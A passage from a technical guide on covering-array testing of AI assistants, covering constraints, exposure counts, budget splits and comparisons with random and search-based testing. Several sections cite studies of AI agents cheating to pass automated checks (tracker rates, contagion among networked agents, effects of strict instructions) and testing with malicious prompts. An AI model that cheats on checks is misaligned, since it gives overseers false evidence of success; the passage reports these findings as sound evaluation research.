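Some constraints follow from others without appearing on the tester's list. Suppose the assistant supports Swahili only with web search and opens spreadsheets only with code execution. Each test uses only one level of tool access, so Swahili can never appear with a spreadsheet. A program that does not derive this constraint will look for a test that cannot exist, or count the pair as missing. Serra and colleagues therefore derive all implied constraints before they start. They also remove any factor whose level the constraints fix, and put it back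 at the end.

The rules may contradict each other, so that no valid test exists. This was true of 76 of the 300 random problems that Serra and colleagues generated, but NIST's generator, ACTS, produced an array for all 76. A tester should therefore check a generator's output against the rules, especially when there are many rules.

It might seem simpler to build an ordinary array and delete the invalid tests afterwards. The trouble is that each deleted test also contains valid combinations. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with five factors:

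- operating system: Windows XP, OS X or Linux
- browser: Internet Explorer or Firefox
- network protocol: IPv4 or IPv6
- processor: Intel or AMD
- database: MySQL, Sybase or Oracle

They list ten tests that together cover every pair of values. Two of these tests use Internet Explorer on OS X or Linux, where it does not run. Deleting both would also remove the only tests that cover six permitted pairs, including Linux with IPv6 and Internet Explorer with Sybase.

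Kuhn and colleagues recommend giving the constraint to the generator instead, and print nine tests that obey it, but none of the nine combines Linux with AMD or with Sybase. Adding a test with Linux, Firefox, IPv4, AMD and Sybase covers both missing pairs. Covering every allowed pair takes at least ten tests. Internet Explorer needs three tests on Windows, one for each database, and Windows needs another with Firefox. OS X and Linux also need three tests each, one for each database.

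### Finding the smallest array under constraints

When every factor has two levels and there are no constraints, a formula gives the minimum number of tests that cover all pairs, and a simple recipe produces the array. Adding constraints makes finding the minimum *NP-hard*, which means a fast method that worked for every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

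When factors have three or more levels, forbidden combinations can make it hard to find even one valid test. For example, if each factor is a country on a map, its three levels are colours, and neighbouring countries can't share a colour, then a valid test is a way to colour the map with three colours. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

With two levels per factor, finding one valid test is easy, but finding the smallest array is still NP-hard. Suppose an assistant has many features, and only some pairs of them may be off together. Each permitted pair must be off together in some test. A test can switch off several features only if every pair among them is permitted, so the tester must cover all permitted pairs with as few compatible sets of features as possible, and that task alone is NP-hard.

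Serra and colleagues developed an exact method for pairs of two-level factors. For a fixed number of tests, it chooses a column of zeros and ones for each factor using integer programming, which finds whole-number solutions to a set of inequalities. The inequalities rule out any two columns that would miss a permitted pair or include a forbidden one. The search starts with the number of tests that would be enough if no combinations were forbidden. If no array of that size exists, it adds one test at a time until it finds one. Otherwise, it removes one test at a time until no array is possible.

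Without constraints, the best arrays have columns with about as many zeros as ones. A constraint can make this impossible. If level 0 of one factor may not appear with level 0 of another, their two columns together must contain more ones than there are tests. In the five-test example above, the language and tool columns have three ones each, six in total. Serra and colleagues conjecture that factors without constraints can always keep balanced columns. A version of their method based on this conjecture solved every problem the original version solved and some others, and it never gave a larger array.

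They also wrote a faster heuristic, which first decides how many ones each column should have and then searches for columns that fit. They tested all the methods on the 300 random problems, which had 10 to 50 factors and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The heuristic matched every optimal size that the exact methods found and solved more than twice as many problems as they did. It found smaller arrays than simulated annealing in 26 cases, but ran out of time in 13, while annealing ran out of time in one. It found smaller arrays than tabu search, another search method, in nine cases and again ran out of time in 13.

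In the problems the exact methods solved, adding one to ten random constraints generally raised the minimum number of tests. With 20 or more, the minimum rose in some cases and fell in others. The exact methods do not yet apply to the four-level assistant or to strengths above 2, where testers still rely on general tools such as ACTS and simulated annealing.

### Checking what the prompts contain

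An array lists the levels for each test, but someone still has to write the prompts. When a language model writes them, a prompt meant to be hostile may only sound urgent.

*STELLAR* gives an idea of how often this happens. Its search method picks levels for features of a request to a car navigation assistant, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the use of slang, and has GPT-4o mini write a matching request. Two experts who had not helped develop the method reviewed 50 of these requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average. According to the paper, some requests may not reflect the intended features.

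If the same rate applied to the assistant, about six or seven of the 100 tests in a strength-3 array would have invalid prompts. Even the 24-test strength-2 array would have only a 20% chance of every prompt being valid. Compact arrays lose the most coverage because they include many combinations only once. If an invalid prompt covers no combinations, the 100-test array would lose between about 3% and 6.5% of its three-way combinations on average. A prompt with only one wrong level loses less coverage, since 84 of its 120 three-way combinations remain correct. The true rate is also uncertain. If three out of 50 requests are invalid, its 95% upper limit is about 15%.

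*STELLAR* also changes some tests after choosing their levels. For instance, if the venue is a car repair shop, a rule removes the cuisine. This is harmless in a search, which can try the cuisine again later, but it can remove a required combination from a covering array. If only one test combined Italian food with a minimum rating of 4, removing its cuisine loses that pair. *STELLAR* also discards requests that are too similar. In a covering array, two prompts that differ only in tone may look like duplicates even though both may be necessary.

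The remedy is to measure coverage from the prompts themselves:

1. Record the levels that each prompt actually has. A program can count words and read the tool settings, but tone or the user's stated role needs a human or a second model to judge it.
2. Replace the intended levels in the table with the recorded ones.
3. List the permitted combinations that no longer appear in any test.
4. Rewrite the faulty prompts, or add tests that include as many of the missing combinations as possible.
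5. Check the new prompts in the same way, and repeat until nothing is missing.

The total in the third step should exclude forbidden combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that the tests include. The five tests under the English-speaker constraint include all 11 valid pairs, so their coverage is 100%. Counting the impossible pair would give 92%, which no additional test could raise.

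If the faults are random, repair takes few extra prompts. At a validity rate of 93.5%, the tester needs about 107 prompts on average to fill 100 tests correctly, assuming the check catches every bad prompt. If it misses half of them, about three of the 100 tests will still be wrong.

Systematic faults are harder to fix than random ones. The model writing the prompts may fail to produce a hostile message from a patient, or may slip into English whenever a Swahili prompt concerns software. Rewriting will keep failing for the same combinations, and these may be the ones most likely to trigger a failure in the assistant, particularly if the assistant is similar to the model that wrote the prompts. If users could plausibly send such a message, a person should write that prompt. The tester should add a constraint and rebuild the array only if the combination cannot occur.

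## How many prompts to test per combination

The array sizes so far guarantee a failing row only if a trigger always causes a failure. If a trigger makes one answer in ten fail, a tester who covers it once will see a pass nine times out of ten. The tester has to decide how many tests to run for each combination, and whether to use them for more prompts in the same cells or for new cells.

### How often a trigger has to appear

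Each test that contains a combination is an exposure of that combination. If a fresh prompt with the trigger fails with probability p, and the results are independent, then n exposures all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

In a balanced design for the ten-factor assistant, each s-way combination appears in one of every 4<sup>s</sup> tests. The number of tests needed, shown in the next table, is therefore the number of exposures times 4<sup>s</sup>.

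| Failure probability p | Exposures needed | Tests for a two-way trigger | Tests for a three-way trigger | Tests for a four-way trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 30% | 9 | 144 | 576 | 2,304 |
| 10% | 29 | 464 | 1,856 | 7,424 |
| 5% | 59 | 944 | 3,776 | 15,104 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,784 | 19,136 | 76,544 |

A three-way trigger that always causes a failure takes 100 tests to find with the best published array. If the trigger causes a failure only 10% of the time (p = 10%), finding it takes almost 19 times as many tests, even with perfect balance. The choice of p therefore matters as much as the choice of strength. For planning, p should be the threshold from earlier, the lowest failure rate the developer would act on.

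Published rates give some idea of what to expect, but most are averages. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Four recent models cheated at rates of 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol), 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) and 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen). If each model cheated at the same rate everywhere, a tester would need 373, 271, 36 and 15 exposures respectively for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

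Gray Swan averages each rate over 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A tester who used that one scenario would need only 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat. Results for single scenarios are also imprecise, because Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario only five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent that cheats in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of getting through five runs without cheating.

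An average failure rate can hide a condition under which failures are much more common. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) placed AI agents in networks of 256 and recorded which ones cheated to pass an automated check. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If the neighbour's behaviour were a factor with four equally common levels, and only one of them were cheating, the average rate would be 12.5%. At that rate, it would take 23 exposures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but six would be enough if the neighbour were always cheating.

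The rate can also depend on a factor the tester has already listed, such as the operator's instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Estimates of the ordinary rate also differ between studies, from 3.4% of successful runs in an earlier study to 37.1% in Kouremetis. A tester would need 87 exposures at the lower rate but only seven at the higher, so the lower estimate is the safer basis for a plan.

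All these numbers assume that nothing fails without the trigger. If 2% of ordinary answers fail, one failure is weak evidence that the trigger matters, and the tester has to compare rates. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 90 exposures instead of 29, if the tester flags a combination after at least five failures and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. A high ordinary rate also makes it harder to attribute common failures to the trigger. In another of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, but so did 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Telling those two rates apart takes about 19 exposures, although three would usually be enough to see some cheating.

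### Covering every combination many times

The *index* of a covering array, λ, is the minimum number of times each t-way combination appears. Ordinary covering arrays have an index of 1. Dougherty recommends a higher index for systems whose results vary, and points out that five correct results in a row make a fault much less likely than one does. How much less likely depends on p. A trigger with p = 50% goes undetected in five exposures only 3% of the time, compared with 59% for a trigger with p = 10%.

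The simplest way to raise the index is to stack λ copies of an ordinary array and write new prompts for each copy. This multiplies the number of tests by λ, so the total grows as λ × log k. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) proves that the minimum number of tests grows only as log k + λ when the strength and the number of levels are fixed. The best earlier result had λ × log log k in place of λ.

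Lengthening a random array takes fewer rows than copying it because random rows already repeat many combinations. In the assistant's 569 random rows, the average three-way combination appears almost nine times, and the last rows are needed only to cover the few combinations still missing. Each copy of the array repeats those extra rows, while a longer random array needs them only once. Raising the assistant's index from 1 to 29 with a longer array takes about 100 more rows for each extra appearance, compared with 569 for each extra copy.

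In one of Calbert and Dougherty's examples, with 2,000 seven-level factors at strength 6, their bound is 5,964,087 rows for an index of 1 and 9,073,425 for an index of 10. Guaranteeing ten times as many appearances of each six-factor combination of levels raises the bound by 52%.

For the assistant, finding a three-way trigger with p = 10% takes 29 exposures, so the tester needs an array with strength 3 and an index of 29. The expected number of combinations that appear fewer than λ times in N random rows is

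C(k, t) × v<sup>t</sup> × Σ C(N, i) × q<sup>i</sup> × (1 − q)<sup>N−i</sup>,

where q is 1/v<sup>t</sup> and the sum runs from i = 0 to λ − 1. This falls below 1 at about 3,400 rows. Stacking 29 copies of the 569-row array takes 16,501. With 100 factors instead of ten, the random-row figure rises only to about 4,200, while stacking takes 29,754.

That comparison makes the random rows look better than they should, because the stack uses a much longer array than necessary. The next table compares more ways to include every three-way combination at least 29 times.

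| Method for the ten-factor assistant | Tests |
|---|---|
| Lower limit, 29 × 64 | 1,856 |
| Seven copies of a balanced 256-test array and one 100-test array | 1,892 |
| 29 copies of the best published array (100 tests) | 2,900 |
| Random rows | about 3,400 |
| 29 copies of an array from a general tool (151 tests) | 4,379 |
| 29 copies of the 569-row array | 16,501 |

Stacking copies of the best published array takes fewer tests than using random rows, and stacking the balanced array takes fewer still. The balanced array is the 256-test array built earlier from sums of four numbers, and it contains each three-way combination exactly four times. Seven copies give 28 appearances of each combination, and the 100-test array adds at least one more. The total is 1,892 tests, 36 above the lower limit.

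For two-level factors, building the array directly can take fewer tests than stacking copies of even the smallest array. Six tests cover all pairs of ten two-level factors once, so stacking takes 30 tests for an index of 5 and 60 for an index of 10. Dougherty's programs produced arrays of 24 and 44 tests, close to the lower limits of 20 and 40. For 18 factors and an index of 5, they produced an array of 27 tests, while stacking an optimal eight-test array takes 40.

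The staged search raises the index by one or more at each stage, then starts the next stage from a new list of the combinations that still appear in too few tests. In the case with 44 tests, choosing the stages well cut the computing time from 9.6 seconds to less than 0.1 seconds. A tester with a small problem should therefore try a balanced array and a staged search before relying on a general bound. The bound is more useful with hundreds of factors, where compact arrays are harder to find.

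A tester who stacks copies of the array should shuffle the names of the levels in each copy. For example, the rows that were in Spanish in the first copy might be in Hindi in the second. This leaves the three-way coverage unchanged but can add new four-way combinations. For some groups of four factors, the 256-test array contains only 64 of the 256 combinations, four times each, and identical copies would never cover the other 192.

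### Random cells compared with balanced designs

Structured arrays are most valuable when failures are certain. When failures are rare, random cells are almost as good at finding any particular trigger.

Let q be the share of cells that contain the trigger, which is 1/64 for a three-way trigger of the assistant. In a balanced design with N tests, exactly qN tests contain it, and all of them pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>qN</sup>. In a random design, each test contains the trigger with probability q and then fails with probability p. All N tests pass with probability (1 − pq)<sup>N</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−pqN</sup> when pq is small. The two designs miss the trigger equally often when

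random tests / balanced tests = −ln(1 − p) / p.

This ratio is 1.005 at p = 1%, 1.05 at 10%, 1.39 at 50% and 2.56 at 90%. It grows without limit as p approaches 100%, because a random design, unlike a balanced one, cannot make detection certain.

The number of exposures varies by chance in a random design. Having a few exposures fewer than average lowers the chance of finding a trigger more than having the same number extra raises it, because a trigger that has already appeared many times would probably have been found anyway. If p is small, even the twentieth exposure adds almost as much to that chance as the first, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

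At p = 10%, 1,856 balanced tests miss a particular three-way trigger 4.7% of the time. Random tests do equally well with 1,954, which is 98 more. The 3,400 random tests in the table above meet a stricter requirement, that each of the 7,680 three-way combinations appears at least 29 times. With 1,954 random tests, the average combination appears about 30 times, but the least common one probably appears only about a dozen times. With a dozen appearances, the tests would miss a trigger there 28% of the time.

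A balanced design costs no more to run, so it is still the better choice when available. But if a team already has thousands of varied prompts whose levels are roughly balanced and independent, replacing them with a structured array would do little to help catch rare failures. The comparison also assumes that each level appears equally often in the random tests. A collection of real user prompts may include very few in Swahili, so far fewer tests would contain a trigger involving Swahili.

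### Splitting a fixed budget

With a budget of about 3,000 tests, a team could run many prompts in a few cells or a single prompt in each of many. Suppose it uses M random cells with r prompts in each, and all results are independent once the cells are fixed. A cell reveals the trigger only if it contains the trigger and at least one of its r prompts fails. The chance that no cell reveals it is

(1 − q × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>r</sup>))<sup>M</sup>.

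The next table uses the random-row bounds for strengths 2, 3 and 4 as the numbers of cells, with p = 10%.

| Cells × prompts | Total tests | Chance of missing a two-way trigger | Three-way trigger | Four-way trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 × 30 | 3,060 | 0.2% | 21% | 68% |
| 569 × 5 | 2,845 | under 0.01% | 2.6% | 40% |
| 2,783 × 1 | 2,783 | under 0.01% | 1.3% | 34% |

The plan with one prompt per cell is best for three-way and four-way triggers, even though it has the fewest tests. Running thirty prompts in one cell is wasteful because, if the cell contains a trigger, the first ten already have a 65% chance of revealing it. The other twenty mostly find the same trigger again or test a cell that doesn't contain one. The same thirty prompts would try 30 different sets of combinations if they were spread over 30 cells.

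Going from 102 cells to 569 gains much more than going from 569 to 2,783. The 102 random cells leave out about 20% of three-way combinations, and running more prompts per cell can't make up for that.

The benefit of more cells also depends on p. At p = 50%, the three plans miss a three-way trigger 20%, 0.02% and almost 0% of the time. At p = 1%, all three miss it about 65% of the time, so the split hardly matters and the team needs a larger budget.

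With structured arrays, testing more combinations with fewer prompts each still works better, but by a smaller margin. Running 30 prompts on each row of the 100-test array takes 3,000 tests and misses a three-way trigger at most 4.2% of the time, because every three-way combination appears in at least one row. Running one prompt on each row of 12 shuffled copies of the 256-test array takes 3,072 tests and misses it 0.6% of the time. For a four-way trigger, the first plan misses at least 63% of the time, and the second misses between 28% and 34% of the time, depending on the factors involved.

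Testing more cells also protects against factors the team hasn't listed and interactions it has underestimated. Suppose the three-way trigger causes failures 20% of the time in half of the cells that contain it and never in the other half, perhaps because a fourth factor matters. The average is still 10%, but the plan with 102 cells now misses the trigger 45% of the time instead of 21%, and the plan with 569 cells misses it 5.0% of the time instead of 2.6%. The plan with one prompt per cell still misses it 1.3% of the time, because each test uses a new cell, so only the average failure rate matters.

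### When to use several prompts per cell

Testing several prompts per cell makes sense when the cell takes a lot of work to set up. To test the assistant on the thirtieth turn of a conversation, someone has to produce the previous 29 turns. A cell with a working ordering system and a realistic spreadsheet also takes preparation. Once a cell is ready, extra prompts take little additional work.

The best number of prompts is the one that gives the highest chance of revealing a trigger for each dollar spent. If setting up a cell costs as much as C prompts, the tester should choose r to maximise

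(1 − (1 − p)<sup>r</sup>) / (C + r).

| Set-up cost of a cell, in prompts | Best number of prompts at p = 50% | At p = 10% | At p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 | 57 |

For small p, the best number of prompts per cell is roughly the square root of 2C/p, where C is the cost of setting up a cell divided by the cost of one prompt. If set-up costs as much as five prompts and p = 10%, the best number is eight, which finds 2.6 times as many triggers per dollar as a single prompt. The table applies when prompts in the same cell are independent. If they share a conversation history or a document, their results will tend to agree, and the best number is lower.

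The other reason to repeat a cell is to measure its own failure rate. Estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 prompts if the rate is near 10%, and about 96 if it is near 50%. A company might need this estimate for a setting that many customers use, or to check whether a particular failure has become less common in a new version.

A tester can measure a combination's average failure rate by pooling the different cells that contain it, without repeating any cell. In the plan with 12 copies of the 256-test array, each pair of levels appears 192 times, which is enough to estimate a 10% failure rate to within about four percentage points, even with one prompt per row.

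Kouremetis's experiment ran each combination of 22 models, 23 tasks and three sets of instructions once, for a total of 1,518 runs. Each set of instructions therefore has 506 runs, enough to establish that the strictest set reduced cheating from 33.0%. Results for single models are much less certain, because each model has only 23 runs per set. Kouremetis reports that the instructions made four models cheat more, but with 23 runs, a measured rate of 33% is uncertain by about 19 percentage points, so some of those increases may be due to chance. Checking them would require repeated runs.

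In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 science questions, repeating each question 100 times in each of four wordings. With the standard wording, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly every time and about 47% correctly in most attempts. So for roughly one question in six, it was usually right but sometimes wrong, and a single attempt would often have missed the errors.

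Meincke and colleagues were right to repeat each question, since they wanted to know how reliably the models answered it. A tester looking for unknown triggers with the same 19,800 attempts per wording would do better to ask many more questions.

### Fresh prompts and repeated prompts

In the calculations so far, each test uses a new prompt. Rerunning a prompt takes less work than writing a new one, but it may add little information, because some prompts in a cell nearly always fail and others almost never do.

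In the extreme case, one prompt in ten fails every time and the other nine never fail. A tester who picks one prompt and runs it 30 times then has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. With 30 fresh prompts run once each, that chance is 4.2%, the same as if every prompt failed 10% of the time. The next table compares three ways to run 30 tests in a cell that contains the trigger. In the middle case, failure rates vary enough between prompts that the outcomes of two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

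| Tests in the cell | Chance of a miss if every prompt fails 10% of the time | Middle case | If 10% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, run once each | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Six prompts, run five times each | 4.2% | 24% | 53% |
| One prompt, run 30 times | 4.2% | 66% | 90% |

Fresh prompts are never worse at finding a failure, and the tester doesn't need to know which case applies.

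Real models seem to lie between the extremes. Wan and Wang's re-runs of identical inputs and the mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* are closer to the case where each prompt either always fails or never fails. But Meincke and colleagues found plenty of variation between repeats, even with the models' temperature set to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing words. Repeating a prompt a few times can therefore be informative, and it is the only way to learn how often that prompt fails.

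Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model answers a particular question correctly. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with "Please", and another 63 points less often. These were the largest differences among 198 questions, but with 100 attempts per wording they are far too large to be chance. Averaged over all the questions, the two wordings gave almost the same result. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025), which tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios, also found that cheating was highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. A combination's failure rate is therefore an average over wordings, and a tester who uses only one wording may pick an unrepresentative one.

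Fresh prompts can also be less varied than they look. If a language model writes all 30 from one template, they may share a phrase that prevents the failure. Thirty questions that each end the same long conversation share everything that came before. The tester can reduce this problem by varying the template, subject matter and writer, and by recording which prompts share a source. If the prompts from one source always pass or fail together, the tester should count them as one exposure.

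The plan with one prompt per cell also needs varied wording. If all 2,783 prompts come from a single template, the tests could all miss a failure that depends on wording.

### What a clean result shows

If every test passes, the limit used earlier for unseen trigger orders also applies to the failure probability p. After n exposures without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. The next table gives the limits for the assistant after 3,000 balanced tests.

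| Order of the combination | Exposures of each combination | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 47 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 12 | 23% |
| 5 | 3 | 64% |

The 3/n shortcut gives slightly higher limits for the larger orders, 6.4% for order 3 and 26% for order 4. The 3,000 tests therefore give strong evidence about single levels and pairs, but they would miss a four-way trigger with p = 10% about 28% of the time.

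If every test passed, the 6.2% upper limit on failure probability applies to all 7,680 three-way combinations at once, without a stricter calculation. If even one combination had a failure probability above 6.2%, its own 47 exposures would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. This reasoning doesn't hold if some tests failed and the tester then looks for combinations without failures, because with so many combinations a few will have no failures by luck. The limit that holds for all of those at once is about 22%.

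The limits also depend on the actual number of exposures. In 3,000 random tests, the least common three-way combination probably appears only about two dozen times, so its limit is about 12%. If the 3,000 tests are 600 prompts run five times each, and each prompt either always or never fails, a three-way combination has about nine useful exposures, and its limit rises from 6.2% to 27%.

Faulty prompts and missed failures weaken the result further. If 93.5% of prompts are valid, as in *STELLAR*'s review, and the person or model judging answers notices 80% of failures, the tests detect failures at only about 75% of their true rate. The limit then rises from 6.2% to 8.3% for a three-way combination and from 23% to 30% for a four-way combination.

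Even a low limit can allow many failures in a widely used product. A three-way combination that fails 6.2% of the time and appears in one conversation out of 64 causes about one failure per 1,000 conversations. If users' conversations had the same mix of levels as the tests, an assistant with a million conversations a day could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail almost 1,000 times a day from that combination alone.

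## How covering arrays compare with other ways of choosing tests

A tester with a fixed budget can use a covering array, choose tests at random, start with the conditions that look hardest, or use a search that learns from earlier failures. Studies seem to disagree about which method is best, largely because they measure different things.

### Three goals

A tester may want to find as many failures as possible, to find every kind of failure, or to support a claim about the failures that remain. A method can be very good for one of these goals and poor for another.

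Suppose the ten-factor assistant always fails on Spanish prompts with the ordering system, and an unrelated three-way combination makes it fail 10% of the time. If a team spreads 1,000 tests evenly over the cells, about 64 fail, nearly all from the first cause. The team has about an 80% chance of seeing the rarer failure at least once.

Suppose a search runs 200 such tests, finds the pattern in the Spanish orders, and runs the other 800 on those orders. It records more than 800 failures, about 13 times as many. But the chance of noticing the rarer failure falls to about 27%, because the last 800 tests all fail anyway. The search also runs only about 190 tests outside the Spanish orders, compared with about 940 in the even plan, so it supports a much weaker claim about the rest of the assistant.

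### Random tests in conventional software

The oldest comparisons are between covering arrays and random tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's 2010 guide measures how many combinations random tests include when there are as many of them as rows in an array from NIST's generator. These are the results for ten four-level factors:

| Strength | Tests in the array | Combinations included by as many random tests | Random tests needed to include all |
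|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 86.4% | 145 |
| 3 | 151 | 89.9% | 914 |
| 4 | 657 | 92.9% | 2,256 |

If a failure always occurs when its trigger is present, and the trigger order equals the array's strength, the array is 7 to 14 percentage points more likely to detect the failure than the same number of random tests. The gap is wider for the smallest published arrays, with 24, 100 and 508 tests, because the same numbers of random tests include only 79%, 79% and 86% of the combinations. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* similarly reports a difference of 10–30% in most cases. It also examines adaptive random testing, which makes each new test as different as possible from the earlier ones. This can improve greatly on plain random testing, depending on the implementation.

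The gap matters more when a system has several faults. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, if random tests include a share c of the combinations, the chance that they include all m independent triggers is c<sup>m</sup>. With ten three-way triggers and 151 random tests, this chance is about 34%.

According to the same guide, arrays detected more failures in most experiments on real programs, and some experiments showed no difference. In one of these experiments, described in *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked for settings that made a simulated computer network deadlock. The simulator had 14 factors and about 31 million cells.

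The strength-2 covering array had 28 tests and found no deadlocks, while random test sets of the same size found 0.25 to 0.75 on average. At strength 3, the two methods found about the same number. The strength-4 array had 752 tests and found 14 deadlocks, while random sets found 10 to 13 on average.

The researchers suggest that the strength-2 array did worse than the random tests because it included fewer large combinations. It contained 43% of the four-way combinations, compared with 50% for the random tests. This is a real disadvantage of compact arrays, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. About 2% of all settings caused a deadlock, so 28 random tests would find none more than half the time. The study used only one array at each strength, and the difference at strength 4 could also be due to chance.

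### An experiment with every combination

Wan and Wang's study of questions about pictures gives a clearer comparison, because they ran every combination and could work out what any smaller set of tests would have missed. The questions came in equal numbers from three public collections, and the four models were BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They changed each picture in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typing slips, neighbouring keys, confused letters, spacing and capitals). Each change had four levels, so combining the 20 picture conditions with the 20 question conditions gives the 400 joint conditions per question.

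Some questions passed every single-change test but failed under at least one joint condition. Wan and Wang compared how many of these affected questions each method would find with 25 joint tests per question:

- Random choice picks any of the joint conditions with equal chance.
- The covering arrays are the 64 strength-2 arrays mentioned earlier, which treat the type and level of each change as four factors. The result is their average.
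- Strongest first starts with the highest levels of both changes.
- The learned order ranks the conditions by how often the other three models failed on them, using different pictures.

The next table shows the results for the two Qwen models. The last two columns give the share of questions that passed all the selected tests but would fail under another joint condition. The shares for random choice and the arrays are calculated from Wan and Wang's results.

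| Method | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | Passing questions that still fail elsewhere, Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint tests | 0% | 0% | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Random choice | 43% | 44% | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| Covering arrays | 53% | 57% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Learned order | 80% | 80% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The methods ranked in the same order for LLaVA (40%, 55%, 68% and 79%) and for BLIP-2 (46%, 51%, 61% and 66%). For BLIP-2, the learned order's advantage over strongest first could be due to chance. Strongest first also beat the best of the 64 arrays for every model.

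The arrays did poorly because they had strength 2, while many of the failures left after the single-change screening depended on three or four settings. With 25 tests, an array includes only one in 16 of the four-way combinations. Strength 3 would take 100 tests, and strength 4 would take all 400 conditions. The arrays' guarantee still held, since no question that passed an array's tests had a pair of settings that triggered failure, but the screening had already removed most of the failures this guarantee covers.

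Even the arrays' modest scores come partly from tests that were not in the arrays. In about 44% of the joint conditions, the edit left the question unchanged, so the test repeated one that the model had already passed. Wan and Wang skipped these repeats and replaced them with the strongest remaining conditions. On average, roughly 11 of the 25 tests credited to an array were therefore chosen by strength.

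Strong changes may find so many failures because the effects of separate changes mostly add up, which would make failures most common where both changes are strong. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested combined changes to pictures and text on eight models, and ran each change alone for comparison. Where the models gave scores for their answers, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects in only 16.5% of the joint failures. In the rest, each change pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and the two together were enough to cause one.

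However, some failures that seem to depend on the level of a change may instead depend on which letters changed. Wan and Wang made each level a separate random edit, so a level-3 edit may alter different letters from a level-4 edit of the same question. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 25 conditions with both changes at the top level missed 63 affected questions. Lowering one of the two changes by one level exposed more than half of these.

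The failures also clustered on particular questions. For the Qwen models, an affected question failed under about seven of the 400 conditions on average, and more than three quarters of affected questions failed under at least two. Questions with several failures were about five times as common as they would be if all questions failed independently at the same rate. Most methods find the questions that fail often, but 37 affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 36 for Qwen3-VL failed under exactly one condition. These are difficult to find because a random choice of 25 of the 400 conditions would include the failing one only 6% of the time.

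Chance variation in the answers explains little of this. Most of the Qwen models' failures recurred when Wan and Wang re-ran those tests, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests turned into failures. At least one failure recurred on 97% of the affected questions with Qwen2.5-VL and 95% with Qwen3-VL. Wan and Wang also reviewed 71 of the least certain failures, on questions with only one failing condition, and judged 57 valid.

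The results may not carry over to larger models, because the four tested are open and small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their answers were also mostly repeatable. If a model's answers vary from run to run, a single pass through 25 conditions will miss more failures, however the conditions were chosen.

The learned order also needs a history of failures. For Qwen2.5-VL, collecting that history took about 132,000 calls when it came from the same model and about 349,000 when it came from the other three. Testing 300 new questions with the learned order then took about 12,400 more. Running all 400 joint conditions on each of those questions that passed the single-change tests would have taken at most 53,000 calls in total. A learned order therefore saves calls only if the team already has results from earlier models or will use the history many times.

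### Searching for failures

*STELLAR* scores methods mainly by how many failures they find. It tests six language models on malicious prompts, and also tests car navigation assistants, including one from BMW. It describes each prompt by features such as topic, politeness and spelling errors, using eight features for malicious prompts and 13 for navigation.

The evolutionary search starts with 20 random combinations of features. One language model writes the prompts and another judges the answers. The search then mixes the features of the prompts that came closest to causing a failure, changes a few at random, and keeps the 20 most promising combinations, repeating this for two or three hours. The researchers compared it with random choice and with tests that include four-way combinations. For malicious prompts, they also compared it with ASTRAL, an earlier tool that runs every combination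 of a smaller set of features.

On malicious prompts, a test chosen by the search was on average 2.2 times as likely to fail as one chosen by the best alternative. The share of the search's tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-chat to 80% for Mistral 7B. On navigation, the corresponding ratio between the search and the best alternative averaged 2.5. Random choice and four-way combinations did about equally well, and ASTRAL beat them for only two of the six models.

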